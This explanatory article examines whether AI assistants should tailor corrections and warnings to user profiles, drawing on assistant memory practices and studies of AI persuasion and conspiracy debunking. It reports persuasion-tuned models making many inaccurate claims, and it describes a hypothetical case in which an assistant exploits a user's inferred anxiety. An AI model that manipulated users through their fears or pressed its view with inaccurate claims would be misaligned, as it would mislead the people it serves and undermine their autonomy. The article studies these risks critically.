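# Should AI assistants tailor corrections and warnings to individual user profiles?

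## What does it mean to tailor a correction or a warning?

Tailoring a message means fitting it to the person who will receive it. Health educators have long done this with questionnaires and leaflets, and advertisers and political campaigns do it with data about consumers and voters. AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini can do it during a conversation, because they keep information about their users and can infer more from how they write.

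A correction is a message meant to replace a belief that the evidence contradicts, and a warning is one meant to alert someone to a risk before they act. An assistant can give everyone the same message (a generic message) or tailor it, which means changing it in light of a user profile. The profile is whatever the assistant holds about the user: things the user stated, things it remembers from earlier chats and things it inferred. Whether an assistant should tailor these messages depends partly on what works and partly on autonomy, a person's capacity to form beliefs and make choices by their own reasoning and values.

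### What an assistant holds about a user

OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the possible sources of a profile: past chats, saved memories (single facts kept on a list), custom instructions (standing directions the user writes), stored files, and connected apps such as Gmail. The current conversation is another source, since a user's wording can suggest age, schooling or mood.

Users reveal facts about themselves more or less openly. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) illustrates this with hay fever. One user says that pollen makes them sneeze every spring. Another asks for help with an email that mentions the sneezing and a plan to meet in a tea house instead of the park. The assistant has to guess only with the third user, who never mentions an allergy but describes watery eyes on windy days and asks for tablets that will not cause drowsiness.

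Users rarely ask an assistant to store this information. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from people who had donated their chat histories, and found that ChatGPT had created 96% of them without being asked. Of the entries, 52% had psychological content, mostly wishes and goals but also feelings such as loneliness or a fear of failure. ChatGPT had stored entries for 65 of the 80 participants, including health information for 35% of those 65. A language model acting as judge rated 77% of the entries as stated or paraphrased from what the user had written, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One weakly supported entry, "User likes Nirvana", followed a request for bands like Nirvana.

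In a larger study, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) found a similar balance between user and system across 179,057 conversations from 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. More than 95% of memory entries were saved without an explicit request, and 21% of the conversations contained personal health data. The memory system also tended to turn passing symptoms into lasting diagnostic labels, which affects any later warning that relies on those labels. Both teams detected requests by searching for words such as "remember", so they will have missed a few, though hardly enough to change the result.

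These data predate a change in ChatGPT's memory. Since 2025, ChatGPT has supplemented its list of saved facts with a background process that reads across many chats and summarizes what it finds. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a new memory system built on that process. The new system also revises entries in the user's profile as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a past trip.

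### How the profile reaches the model

An assistant usually gets information about an individual user through the prompt, the text its model reads before answering, rather than through training. Software selects items from the user's profile and adds them to the prompt as ordinary text. Google calls the selection step "context packing". Venkatachary (2026) explains in *Building Personal Intelligence* that one person's emails and photos often exceed by orders of magnitude what even a model with a very large working memory can take in, so the system has to search for the relevant pieces and pack those.

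Experiments follow the same steps on a small scale. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of relationship advice, all 992 participants filled in a long questionnaire. For one group, a model turned each person's scores into a plain-language description (a score of 4 out of 5 on one scale became "often stays on task"), which the researchers placed in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's first message. A second group's chatbot received summaries of that person's earlier sessions instead. Developers can also adjust the model itself, or train a second model to pick the reply that should suit a given user, but adding text to the prompt takes little effort and works with any model.

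Giving a model a fact does not ensure that the model uses it. Feng and colleagues tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences of invented users. They checked whether each system could recall a preference and, separately, whether it took the preference into account when it mattered. The best systems acted on no more than about two-thirds of the preferences they could recall, and the rate was lowest for health and therapy. In the paper's opening example, an assistant has stored a user's peanut allergy and later recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts.

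Users also don't always prefer an answer that uses their profile. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past questions, one written with nine items from their profile in the prompt and one without. When the model was instructed to use the items where relevant, people preferred the personalized answer 38.7% of the time and the plain one 41.9%, with the rest ties. When it was instructed to personalize as much as possible, they preferred the personalized answer 34.6% of the time and the plain one 49.3%. The questions were everyday ones, and the researchers had told participants to leave out sensitive information, so the result provides little evidence about medicines. But it is evidence against the assumption that using more of the profile always improves an answer.

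### What the main assistants do by default

At the end of 2026, most people who use a major assistant have a profile unless they have switched it off.

Claude's memory is on by default for individual users on free and paid plans, according to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. It leaves out health, race, religious beliefs, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in, and then shows a notice each time it saves such information. On company plans, memory is off until the individual turns it on.

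Popular Science describes ChatGPT's memory as on by default, and BGR, a technology site, reported in June 2025 that this held everywhere except the European Union. OpenAI's help page does not give the default. OpenAI acknowledges that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, and a list of sources may appear under a personalized answer, although OpenAI cautions that neither is complete. Even with memory off, ChatGPT may use limited context about a user in "rare, high-risk situations", an exception that bears directly on warnings.

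Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence* reports that Gemini draws on past chats by default. Access to Gmail, Photos and other apps is off until the user connects them, after which Google turns personalization on in every new chat. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, reported that in November 2026 Google began to offer paying adult users in the United States an editable summary of what Gemini remembers. Venkatachary writes that Google aims to keep Gemini from making unprompted assumptions about a user's health. Sattelberg (2026), in *Google will target ads based on Gmail, Photos data*, reported that Google will also use Gmail and Photos data for advertising when a user has the connected-apps feature on.

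These settings determine which warnings an assistant can give. If a user mentions a blood thinner in March and asks about painkillers in June, ChatGPT may well have the medicine on file, but Claude, on its default settings, would not have it in memory. The rule that protects the user's privacy would also leave Claude without the fact it needs to give a good warning.

### Four kinds of tailoring

An assistant with a user profile can adapt a message in different ways. *Tailoring to reasons* means answering the claims and evidence the user gave for a belief. *Tailoring to circumstances* means using facts that change the user's actual risk, such as a medicine they take. *Tailoring to traits* means choosing appeals to suit personality, demographics, ideology or mood. *Tailoring for comprehension* means adjusting language, length or reading level while keeping the content the same, such as by explaining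 a drug label in short sentences to someone learning English. Three invented cases show how much these can differ.

In case A, a user who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks how much ibuprofen to take for a sore knee. Ibuprofen can damage the stomach lining and makes it harder for blood to clot, so taking it with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding. The assistant uses the information about the warfarin to tailor its answer to the user's circumstances. It warns of the bleeding risk and suggests asking a pharmacist for an alternative.

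In case B, a user says they doubt a vaccine because it appeared too quickly to have been tested properly. The assistant addresses that reason by describing the trials and explaining which steps the developers ran at the same time instead of one after another. Someone who worried about a particular ingredient would have received a different reply. This is tailoring to reasons, and it requires no stored profile because the user has just supplied everything the assistant responds to.

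In Case C, the user and the vaccine are the same, but the assistant infers from the phrasing of the messages, and perhaps from older chats, that the user is anxious. It writes a more frightening version that opens with a patient struggling to breathe and returns to that scene at the end. Every sentence may be true, but the user's anxiety has no bearing on whether the vaccine is safe or how dangerous the disease is. It only makes fear more likely to persuade them. This is tailoring to traits, and it is the case most likely to count as manipulation, meaning influence that is wrongful because of how it affects a person's thinking.

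The four kinds of tailoring describe how an assistant uses a fact, and it can use the same fact in more than one way. So a list of what an assistant stores doesn't show which kind of tailoring it does. For example, a user's age is a circumstance when the assistant warns a 72-year-old about a drug that is riskier for older people, but a trait when it picks a story about grandchildren because such stories tend to move people in their seventies. Anxiety can also be a circumstance, if the user asks about a medicine known to make it worse.

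Some tailored messages are hard to classify. If an assistant shortens a warning for a weak reader and leaves out an exception, it has changed the content as well as the wording. An assistant that notices that a user is anxious and writes more calmly is responding to a trait, but it does so to help the user understand the message.

### The older scheme from health communication

Health communication researchers had to decide what counts as tailoring before chatbots existed. A classic definition by Kreuter, Strecher and Glassman, quoted in *Improving photoprotection in adults with xeroderma pigmentosum*, requires that tailoring be based on characteristics that are unique to one person, related to the outcome, and "derived from an individual assessment". An assistant's profile takes the place of that assessment, but users may not know when they are supplying information for it, as patients in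 a health program do when they fill in a form.

*Understanding tailoring in communicating about health* (Hawkins, Kreuter and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes three tailoring strategies. *Personalization*, in the paper's narrow sense, signals to readers that the message is for them, by using their name, claiming that the message was made for them, or setting it in a familiar context. *Feedback* tells people something about themselves. *Content matching* selects material that addresses what keeps a person from the behavior, such as a gap in knowledge or a lack of confidence. *Understanding the utility and application of tailoring messages about health*, a summary from the CDC, the US public health agency, shows all three in one message about exercise. The message refers to the reader's two young children (personalization), observes that the reader exercises less than the recommended amount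 and worries about injury (feedback), and then offers ways around those obstacles (content matching).

The two schemes classify techniques differently. Hawkins and colleagues sorted them by how they make a message more effective, which suits a health program with an undisputed aim. The fourfold division sorts them by how the fact about the user bears on the message. Content matching therefore covers case B, where the assistant answers a stated doubt, but it could also cover a message built around whatever social pressure the reader is most likely to feel. Case A combines feedback ("you take warfarin") with matched content. Much of what Hawkins and colleagues called personalization aims to get the reader's attention without changing the substance of the message.

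### What can change in the message

An assistant can use what it knows about a user to decide which facts to include and in what order. It can also change the tone, add or remove an emotional appeal, and cite a source the user is likely to trust, such as a religious leader or a veterans' group. In marketing research, *A Review and Conceptual Framework for Understanding Personalized Matching Effects in Persuasion* treats matching the content, the source and the setting as separate ways to fit an appeal to its recipient.

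An assistant can also decide whether to give a warning at all. A printed ibuprofen label warns everybody about ulcers, kidney disease, blood thinners and late pregnancy. An assistant could show someone who takes warfarin only the line about blood thinners, and show a healthy 25-year-old nothing. Users have no way to notice that a warning was left out, whereas they can judge a frightening tone when they read it.

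If several of these things change at once, an experiment cannot show which of them mattered. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) avoided this problem by holding the arguments fixed. Its 407 participants read about an invented flood-barrier project and saw what a panel of experts recommended. They then talked to an assistant that gave everyone the same arguments against the recommendation. For some participants, the assistant explained the arguments with analogies from their job, studies or hobbies. For others, it added praise and emojis, did both, or did neither. The plain version was the most persuasive. Participants had no prior views on the project, so the finding may not carry over to a user who already distrusts a vaccine, but it shows that a personal touch can make a message less persuasive even when the arguments are the same.

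### How experiments measure the difference

In most studies of corrections, people rate a belief from 0 to 100 before and after a message. One point on that scale is a percentage point (pp). Suppose three groups start with an average belief of 60 in a false claim. The group that reads nothing relevant ends at 59, the group that reads a generic correction at 50, and the group that reads a tailored correction at 47. Belief ends 12 points lower with the tailored correction than with no correction, and 9 points lower with the generic one, so tailoring lowers belief by a further 3 points.

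Leaving out a comparison group that receives generic answers can mislead even careful researchers. Yazan and colleagues describe political persuasion experiments by Lin and colleagues in which the chatbot personalized its answers for everyone in the first three studies. When the researchers analyzed those conversations afterward, they found that personalization was the most effective strategy. In a fourth study, they added a group that received generic answers and found no significant difference between personalized and generic answers.

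Because studies use different scales, researchers often convert results to Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary). If the standard deviation in the example is 25 points, the generic correction has an effect of 9/25, or d = 0.36, and tailoring adds 3/25, or d = 0.12. If scores follow a bell curve, d = 0.12 means the average person in the tailored group moved further than about 55% of the generic group. With no difference between the groups, that figure would be 50%.

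Effects of that size are hard to detect. Akbulut and colleagues set d = 0.30 as the smallest effect of interest and calculated that they needed about 380 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting it. The required number grows with the inverse square of the effect, so d = 0.12 would require roughly 2,400 people per group. A study with a few hundred participants that finds no benefit from tailoring has therefore ruled out a large benefit, but it could easily have missed one of 3 points.

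## How much persuasive power does a user profile add?

In the largest experiments so far, which concern political opinions, a user profile makes an AI chatbot slightly more persuasive. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, puts the average gain at 0.43 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. Conversations without a profile moved people by about 8.5 points.

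Most research on this question is about microtargeting, which means sending people different persuasive messages based on data about them. Concern about it grew after 2016, amid widely publicized claims that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had microtargeted voters in the Brexit referendum and the US presidential election. The results do not carry over directly to corrections, because an opinion about immigration policy differs from a false belief about a vaccine. But the better experiments isolate whether knowing who a person is helps to change their mind, which matters for both persuasion and correction.

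### When knowing the audience can help

A profile can make a message more persuasive only if different messages work best on different people. Suppose a campaign has two messages and two equally large groups of voters. Message A moves the first group by 9 points and the second by 8, and message B does the reverse. Sending A to everyone moves opinion by 8.5 points on average. Sending each group its better message moves opinion by 9 points, so perfect targeting gains only half a point. If A moved the groups by 14 and 3 points instead, with B again the reverse, perfect targeting would gain 5.5 points. The campaign also has to know which group each voter belongs to, and each voter it misclassifies reduces the gain.

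Political scientists disagree about which version of the example is closer to the truth. Some think people resist facts that threaten their group's identity, so microtargeting has a lot to offer because it lets a persuader appeal to each audience's values. Others think new information moves most people in the same direction by a similar amount, whatever their party or background, so microtargeting has very little to offer.

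### The early experiments and their comparison groups

Much of the case for targeting comes from advertising. In a typical experiment, people rate two phone ads, one written for extraverts and one for introverts, and extraverts often prefer the first. But comparing a matching ad with a mismatched one overstates how much the profile helps. If the matching ad scores 2 points higher than a generic ad and the mismatched ad scores 2 points lower, the experiment finds a 4-point difference, even though replacing the generic ad with the matching one would gain only 2 points. People may also give a high rating to an ad that doesn't change their minds.

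In politics, Tappin and colleagues (2023) tested messages in advance and used machine learning to pick the ones that worked better on particular demographic groups. Language models then removed the need to write the messages beforehand. In 2024, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts built a web application that put each participant's demographic and political data into GPT-4's prompt so that the model could write a message for that person. In their experiment with 8,587 participants, GPT-4's messages were persuasive, but the targeted ones were no more persuasive on average than the untargeted ones, according to the University of Oxford's *Effectiveness of large language models in political microtargeting assessed in new study*.

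Hackenburg offered two explanations. Targeting people with text may not be very effective, or GPT-4 may have been bad at it, since even the best models of the time could not always reproduce the opinions of narrow demographic groups. In the two-message example, either the groups respond in much the same way, or the model cannot tell which message suits which group. The experiment is consistent with both explanations, but better models could improve on the result only if the second is correct.

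Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared targeting with other ways of strengthening a message. In May 2024 they ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another, with 1,819, on teachers' personal political views in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's position in one of four ways:

- a single generic message
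- a single message written from the participant's survey answers
- a six-turn argument
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a counseling technique that draws out a person's own reasons for changing

The researchers expected the generic message to be the weakest and the interview the strongest. All four approaches moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and there was no clear evidence that targeting or conversation worked better than the generic message.

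Despite that result, targeting could have made the messages considerably more persuasive, because the experiments could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more. If the generic message had moved people by 2.5 points and the targeted one by 4, targeting would have increased the effect by 60%, and the researchers could still have missed it.

Some studies that credit personalization with more persuasive power made a different comparison. Yazan and colleagues cite debates run by Salvi and colleagues (2025), in which GPT-4 with personal information about its opponents was more persuasive than human debaters. Personalization helped on topics where people held weak or moderate opinions, but not where they had strong personal feelings. Comparing GPT-4 with human debaters cannot show how much the profile contributed, because GPT-4 differs from them in many other ways, such as how quickly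 it can produce facts.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), personalization seemed to help until the researchers added a group whose conversations were not personalized. The four experiments covered presidential elections in the United States and Poland, a Canadian federal election and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. Short conversations shifted people's preferences more than political advertising usually does, and about a third of the effect remained over a month later. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that David Rand, a senior author, attributed the persuasion to the number of factual claims the chatbots made for their side.

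### The largest test

Detecting a half-point gain takes far more people than these experiments had. Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 and published them in *Science*. The samples total 76,977, but that counts some people more than once. There were 42,357 different participants, all UK adults.

Each participant rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Most then chatted with one of 19 language models, instructed to argue for an assigned position, and rated the statements again afterward. The conversations covered 707 positions and lasted nine minutes on average. In a randomly chosen subset of conversations, the model had information about the participant.

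The researchers tried three ways of using that information:

- **In the prompt.** The model read the participant's initial rating and written explanation before the conversation started.
- **In training.** The researchers trained models further on persuasive conversations from the first experiment. In about half of the training conversations, the model saw the participant's rating and explanation along with nine other items: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in their view, and how important they found the issue.
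- **In choosing replies.** At each turn, the system generated at least 12 possible replies. A second model, trained to predict changes of opinion, picked the most promising one, with or without the same information about the participant.

Across all methods, personalization added 0.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. This pooled figure combines eleven estimates for different studies, types of model and methods. The estimates ranged from −0.20 to +0.94, and four were statistically significant on their own. The widest confidence interval extended to just over 2 points.

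The gain is therefore probably real, and its small size explains why earlier studies didn't detect it. Even the largest of the eleven comparisons, with more than 25,000 conversations, had a standard error of 0.20 points. If the true gain is 0.43 points, a study of that size would find a significant result only a little more than half the time. Argyle and colleagues could therefore have reported "no clear gain" even if the true gain were that large.

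The profiles always included the participant's own explanation of their view, so the experiments combined tailoring to reasons with tailoring to traits, and never tested age, party and ideology alone. If the explanations contributed to the 0.43 points that the profiles added, those traits would have added less by themselves, unless the two kinds of information interfered with each other.

In the comparison group, the model had no profile but still read and replied to what each participant typed, so participants did not all receive the same message. They could also give their reasons in the first turn. The experiments therefore measured what a profile adds to a conversation that already responds to the user, not the value of responding to the user's reasons. Conversation was more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message, by 2.94 points for GPT-4o and 3.60 points for GPT-4.5. Some of that difference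 may come from answering what the person said, and some from saying more.

### What persuaded people instead

Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the models' rhetorical instructions. Models told to supply facts and evidence were 2.29 points more persuasive (95% confidence interval 1.84 to 2.75) than models told only to be as persuasive as they could. This gain was more than five times the gain from a profile.

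Some of the other instructions were to adapt to the listener, and these did worse than the basic version. Telling the model to connect the position to the listener's moral values lowered the effect by 0.78 points, and telling it to draw out the listener's views before arguing lowered it by 1.53. These figures are for language models, and a skilled human might carry out the strategies better. The models also made far fewer factual claims when they followed these instructions. In the third experiment, they made about 2 claims per conversation under the moral instruction, compared with about 22 under the information instruction.

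Across the instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, a profile has the same effect as adding between one and two claims.

Later work suggests that piling on facts does not make every model more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same information instruction on newer models in two experiments with a total of 19,145 participants. In the first experiment, the instruction made no clear difference when the models were pooled. It helped Claude and Grok but made GPT-4.1 much less persuasive. GPT-4.1 raised the share of people on its side by 17.1 percentage points without the instruction and by 12.7 with it. The advantage of information over profiles in the *Science* experiments may therefore be smaller, or even reversed, for some models.

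The best evidence that an AI can be very persuasive by supplying information comes from comparisons with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models instructed to persuade with information moved opinion by about 13.9 points, compared with 8.3 for elite competitive debaters, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary members of the public. The debaters included four world champions, and they had the advantage of choosing the issues and doing about eight hours of paid research.

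The researchers then made the AI write replies of about 50 words and spend about 90 seconds on each. The number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than coached debaters. Its lead over human persuaders had come largely from volume. That lead was significant in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups the researchers examined, which leaves less for microtargeting to improve.

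### Persuasion and accuracy

The methods that made the models more persuasive in the *Science* experiments tended to make them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate 466,769 claims, and they checked a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate overall. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were rated accurate when the model received the information instruction, compared with 78% under the other instructions. With the same instruction, GPT-4.5's share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

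The false claims seem more like a by-product of making so many claims than the cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Still, in the most persuasive combinations of model, instruction, training and profile, the AI made 22.5 claims per conversation and 30% were inaccurate, or almost seven false claims. An assistant that corrected a user's belief this way could introduce several new errors while removing one.

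Users have trouble noticing false claims. In the contests with human experts, people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of false claims they had read (a correlation of 0.05). Checking each claim would not fully solve the problem, because "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission," as Rand told AIhub.

So a developer who wants assistants to give effective corrections can do more by having them present many claims than by giving them user profiles, but presenting many claims is also riskier. Measuring success only by how far beliefs move would reward a model for overwhelming users with claims, whether or not it knew anything about them.

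### When a personal touch adds nothing or does harm

A profile adds so little persuasive power that using it clumsily can cancel the gain. In an experiment by Yazan and colleagues on an invented flood barrier, the plain assistant was the most persuasive. Explaining the arguments through a participant's job or hobby made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive than the plain version, and praise and emojis had a similar effect. An assistant that combined these explanations with praise and emojis was not significantly different from the plain one.

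These estimates are rough because each group had about 100 people. The 95% confidence interval for the job-and-hobby version runs from a loss of about half a point to a loss of more than 13 points. The researchers suggest that the analogies diluted the argument by adding about 21 words unrelated to the budget. The assistant also announced the tailoring with a phrase like "Let me explain it based on your background in" the person's field, which may have made people suspect that it was trying to persuade them. Using the same information without mentioning it might have avoided that reaction, but it would not have been more respectful.

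The style of the answers had no detectable effect on what people decided. With every version of the assistant, between 54% and 60% of the participants who had first accepted the experts' recommendation rejected it after the conversation. Most of the assistant's influence came from simply giving counterarguments.

A field test also found no significant benefit from tailoring. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) had three language models write ads for four demographic groups and ran them on Meta's platforms. The models tailored the ads by adjusting the tone, adding themes relevant to the group, or emphasizing different parts of the source material. None of these strategies significantly increased engagement compared with generic ads, and some reduced it for certain groups.

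Engagement is a poor measure of belief, since whether someone clicks doesn't reliably show whether they changed their mind. The test also targeted groups, whereas an assistant has information about individual users. Its most useful finding is probably that people's survey ratings of the ads could differ from how people behaved when the ads ran. This weakens arguments for targeting that rely on which ad people say they prefer.

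### Would a deeper profile do more?

Teeny and Matz, two psychologists who study personalized persuasion, object that many of these experiments tailored messages to the wrong information. As Yazan and colleagues summarize their argument, appealing to someone's age or party should not make a message more persuasive if that person cares little about it. Tailoring to psychological characteristics, such as personality or moral values, should work better. If Teeny and Matz are right, those experiments understate how much persuasive power a psychological profile could add.

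The objection partly applies to the 2024 experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, which relied on demographic and political data. It applies less to the *Science* experiments, where the profiles included a person's reasons in their own words, their confidence in their view and how much the issue mattered to them. The last of these is close to what Teeny and Matz say is missing.

The published estimates also allow a rough test of whether richer profiles make the models much more persuasive. The first experiment gave the models only a rating and an explanation, and the later two added the nine other items. Averaging the estimates, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives a gain of 0.36 points for the first experiment and 0.49 for the later two. The difference of 0.13 points is smaller than its standard error of about 0.21, so it could easily be due to chance. This is a weak test because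 the experiments also used different models and methods, but it gives no sign that the extra information brought a large improvement.

The models did not receive measured personality profiles in either set of experiments, so that part of the objection remains unanswered. The moral-values instruction produced poor results, but these do not settle it because the models had to infer what their listeners valued. A proper test would measure participants' personality or moral values beforehand, give the model that information for half of them, and compare changes in belief between the two groups. It would need tens of thousands of participants to detect a gain as small as 0.43 points.

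The question matters more for assistants than for campaigns, because an assistant's profile can be much more intimate than a voter file. About half of the ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues examined had psychological content. We can't tell from a survey with nine questions about politics what a persuader could do with months of such material. Nobody has yet run a large enough test of the claim that a deep profile makes an AI far more persuasive.

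### What 0.43 points amounts to

For most of the stronger models, a persuasive conversation had a total effect of 8 to 11 points, so 0.43 points is about 4–5% of the whole. But a small shift can matter across a large population, especially if a decision depends on which side of a threshold people fall.

Suppose beliefs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the profile moves everyone 0.43 points in the same direction. Only people who started less than 0.43 points short of the scale's midpoint would cross it. A bell curve is highest at its average, so the most people cross when the average is at the midpoint. The curve's height there is 1/(25√(2π)), or about 0.016 per point. Multiplying by 0.43 gives 0.0069, or about 7,000 people per million (0.7%). If the average were 20 points from the midpoint, about 5,000 per million would cross.

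The same calculation puts the profile next to other changes that Hackenburg and colleagues tested.

| Change | Gain in points | Most people it could carry across the midpoint, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a user profile | 0.43 | 7,000 |
| Instructing the model to supply information | 2.29 | 37,000 |
| Using a conversation instead of a fixed message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 | 47,000 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 | 56,000 |
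| Having the conversation at all, without a profile | 8.5 | 135,000 |

Many people choose 0, 50 or 100, so real opinions do not follow a neat bell curve. If a large group were just below the midpoint, more than 7,000 per million could cross it. Crossing it also need not change what anyone does, since someone who moves from 49.8 to 50.2 has barely changed their mind.

The larger uncertainty is whether the effect exists outside a survey. The participants were paid and spent an average of nine minutes discussing politics with a chatbot, which few people may choose to do in their own time. The effects also fade. In the first *Science* experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the contests with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the profile's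 contribution fades at these rates, the 7,000 people per million become about 2,700 after a month and about 1,000 after most of a year. If only one person in twenty would have had the conversation, that 1,000 falls to about 50.

A user profile could add more persuasive power for an assistant than for a survey chatbot, because people return to an assistant by choice, often for years, and it could repeat or refine an appeal that had worked before. None of these experiments measured that kind of repeated influence.

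The average also doesn't show how the gain is distributed. If a profile added 4.3 points for one person in ten and nothing for the rest, the average would still be 0.43. The people affected might be those whose fears the system had learned to use, like the anxious user in case C. The profile could then have a considerable effect on the people with the most reason to object, even though the average is negligible.

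## Do tailored corrections work better than generic ones?

Corrections that address a person's own reasons for a belief can weaken even beliefs that psychologists long considered almost immune to evidence. But researchers have mostly compared tailored corrections with no correction at all, so it is not yet clear how much of the effect comes from the tailoring.

### The original experiments

Research on AI debunking grew quickly after *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier corrections had offered the wrong facts. Two people can believe the same theory on different evidence, and a generic rebuttal may address neither person's. A common view at the time was that facts should make little difference, because people believe conspiracy theories that satisfy a need, such as for certainty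 or for feeling unique.

Participants described, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them. The language model GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into a short statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who rated it 50 or higher. The model then read the explanations and ratings of some of these participants and tried to talk them out of their beliefs in three-round conversations that averaged 8.4 minutes. A control group talked to the model about a neutral topic.

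In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group (d = 1.15). More than a quarter of the debunking group ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The effect had not measurably shrunk at follow-ups ten days and two months later. In the second experiment, the difference between groups was 12.3 points (d = 0.79).

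*Science* later issued an expression of concern about the article. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published analysis did not apply the screening rules as the article described them, and that a coding error had put stray rows into the public dataset. Retraction Watch reports in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data. The exact figures of 16.8 and 12.3 points may shift a little, but the main analyses, which now include 2,044 people, still show a reduction of about 20% that lasts two months.

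Later experiments extended this finding. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* varied whether 955 participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert, and conspiracy beliefs fell by similar amounts in both groups. Rand, in *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism*, reports that belief fell substantially among 1,224 Americans who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory, a kind of belief often tied to identity.

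The 2024 experiments can't isolate the effect of tailoring because their control group received no correction. The 16.8-point drop in belief combines the effects of the facts, the back-and-forth, and the fit between the replies and the person's reasons. If a generic rebuttal of the same theory would have lowered belief by 10 points, the back-and-forth and tailoring together added about 7, but if it would have lowered belief by 16, they added less than 1.

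### Taking the conversation apart

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the conversation at a time to see what made it effective. They ran two experiments, the first with GPT-4 and the second with GPT-5.2, on a total of 2,193 participants whose starting belief averaged just over 80.

| Version | What changed | People | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
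| **First experiment** | | | |
| Full conversation | Nothing | 333 | 10.9 |
| Inform only | The AI's instructions were to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| Short replies | The AI wrote about half as much | 137 | 13.8 |
| Debate | Participants expected a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
| Open aim | Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
| Plain statement | The statement participants rated left out their own evidence | 164 | 13.3 |
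| Early rating | Participants rated their belief before giving their evidence in detail | 137 | 10.3 |
| No facts | The AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | | | |
| Full conversation | Nothing | 336 | 14.6 |
| Single message | One tailored message replaced the conversation | 364 | 11.8 |
| Unrelated topic | No correction | 203 | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, only barring the AI from using facts clearly weakened the correction, reducing its effect by about 7 points after adjustment for people's starting beliefs. Announcing the AI's aim reduced the effect by about 1.8 points, which could easily be due to chance. A correction can evidently have a large effect even when the AI announces its aim, although the data are also compatible with the announcement reducing the effect by as much as 6 points.

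The short replies reduced belief at least as much as the full ones, even though they contained a third fewer factual claims. Length mattered less than the political experiments might suggest. *Just the Facts* suggests that finding the right counterevidence may matter more than presenting a lot of it. That would favor tailoring if different people need different counterevidence.

Warmth had no visible benefit. When instructed only to inform, the model largely stopped validating participants and looking for common ground, and their belief fell just as much. The no-facts model stayed warm. It told stories, drew analogies and, in 91% of its opening messages, asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as 9/11 victims.

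These comparisons could reliably detect only large differences. In the first experiment, researchers had a good chance of detecting a change only if it added or removed 6 or 7 points, more than half of the full effect. The estimate for the single message is a little more precise. It kept an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%. The back-and-forth probably helps somewhat, but a single message can produce most of the effect.

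The experiments do not isolate the effect of tailoring, because every version of the correction addressed the belief that the participant had just described. The full conversation and the single message both contained facts and responded to the individual. The no-facts version only responded to the individual, and it achieved little. The unrelated conversation did neither. No group received a generic correction, with facts about their theory from a source that didn't know why they believed it. So the results show that tailoring is weak without facts, but not whether an untailored factual correction would also be weak.

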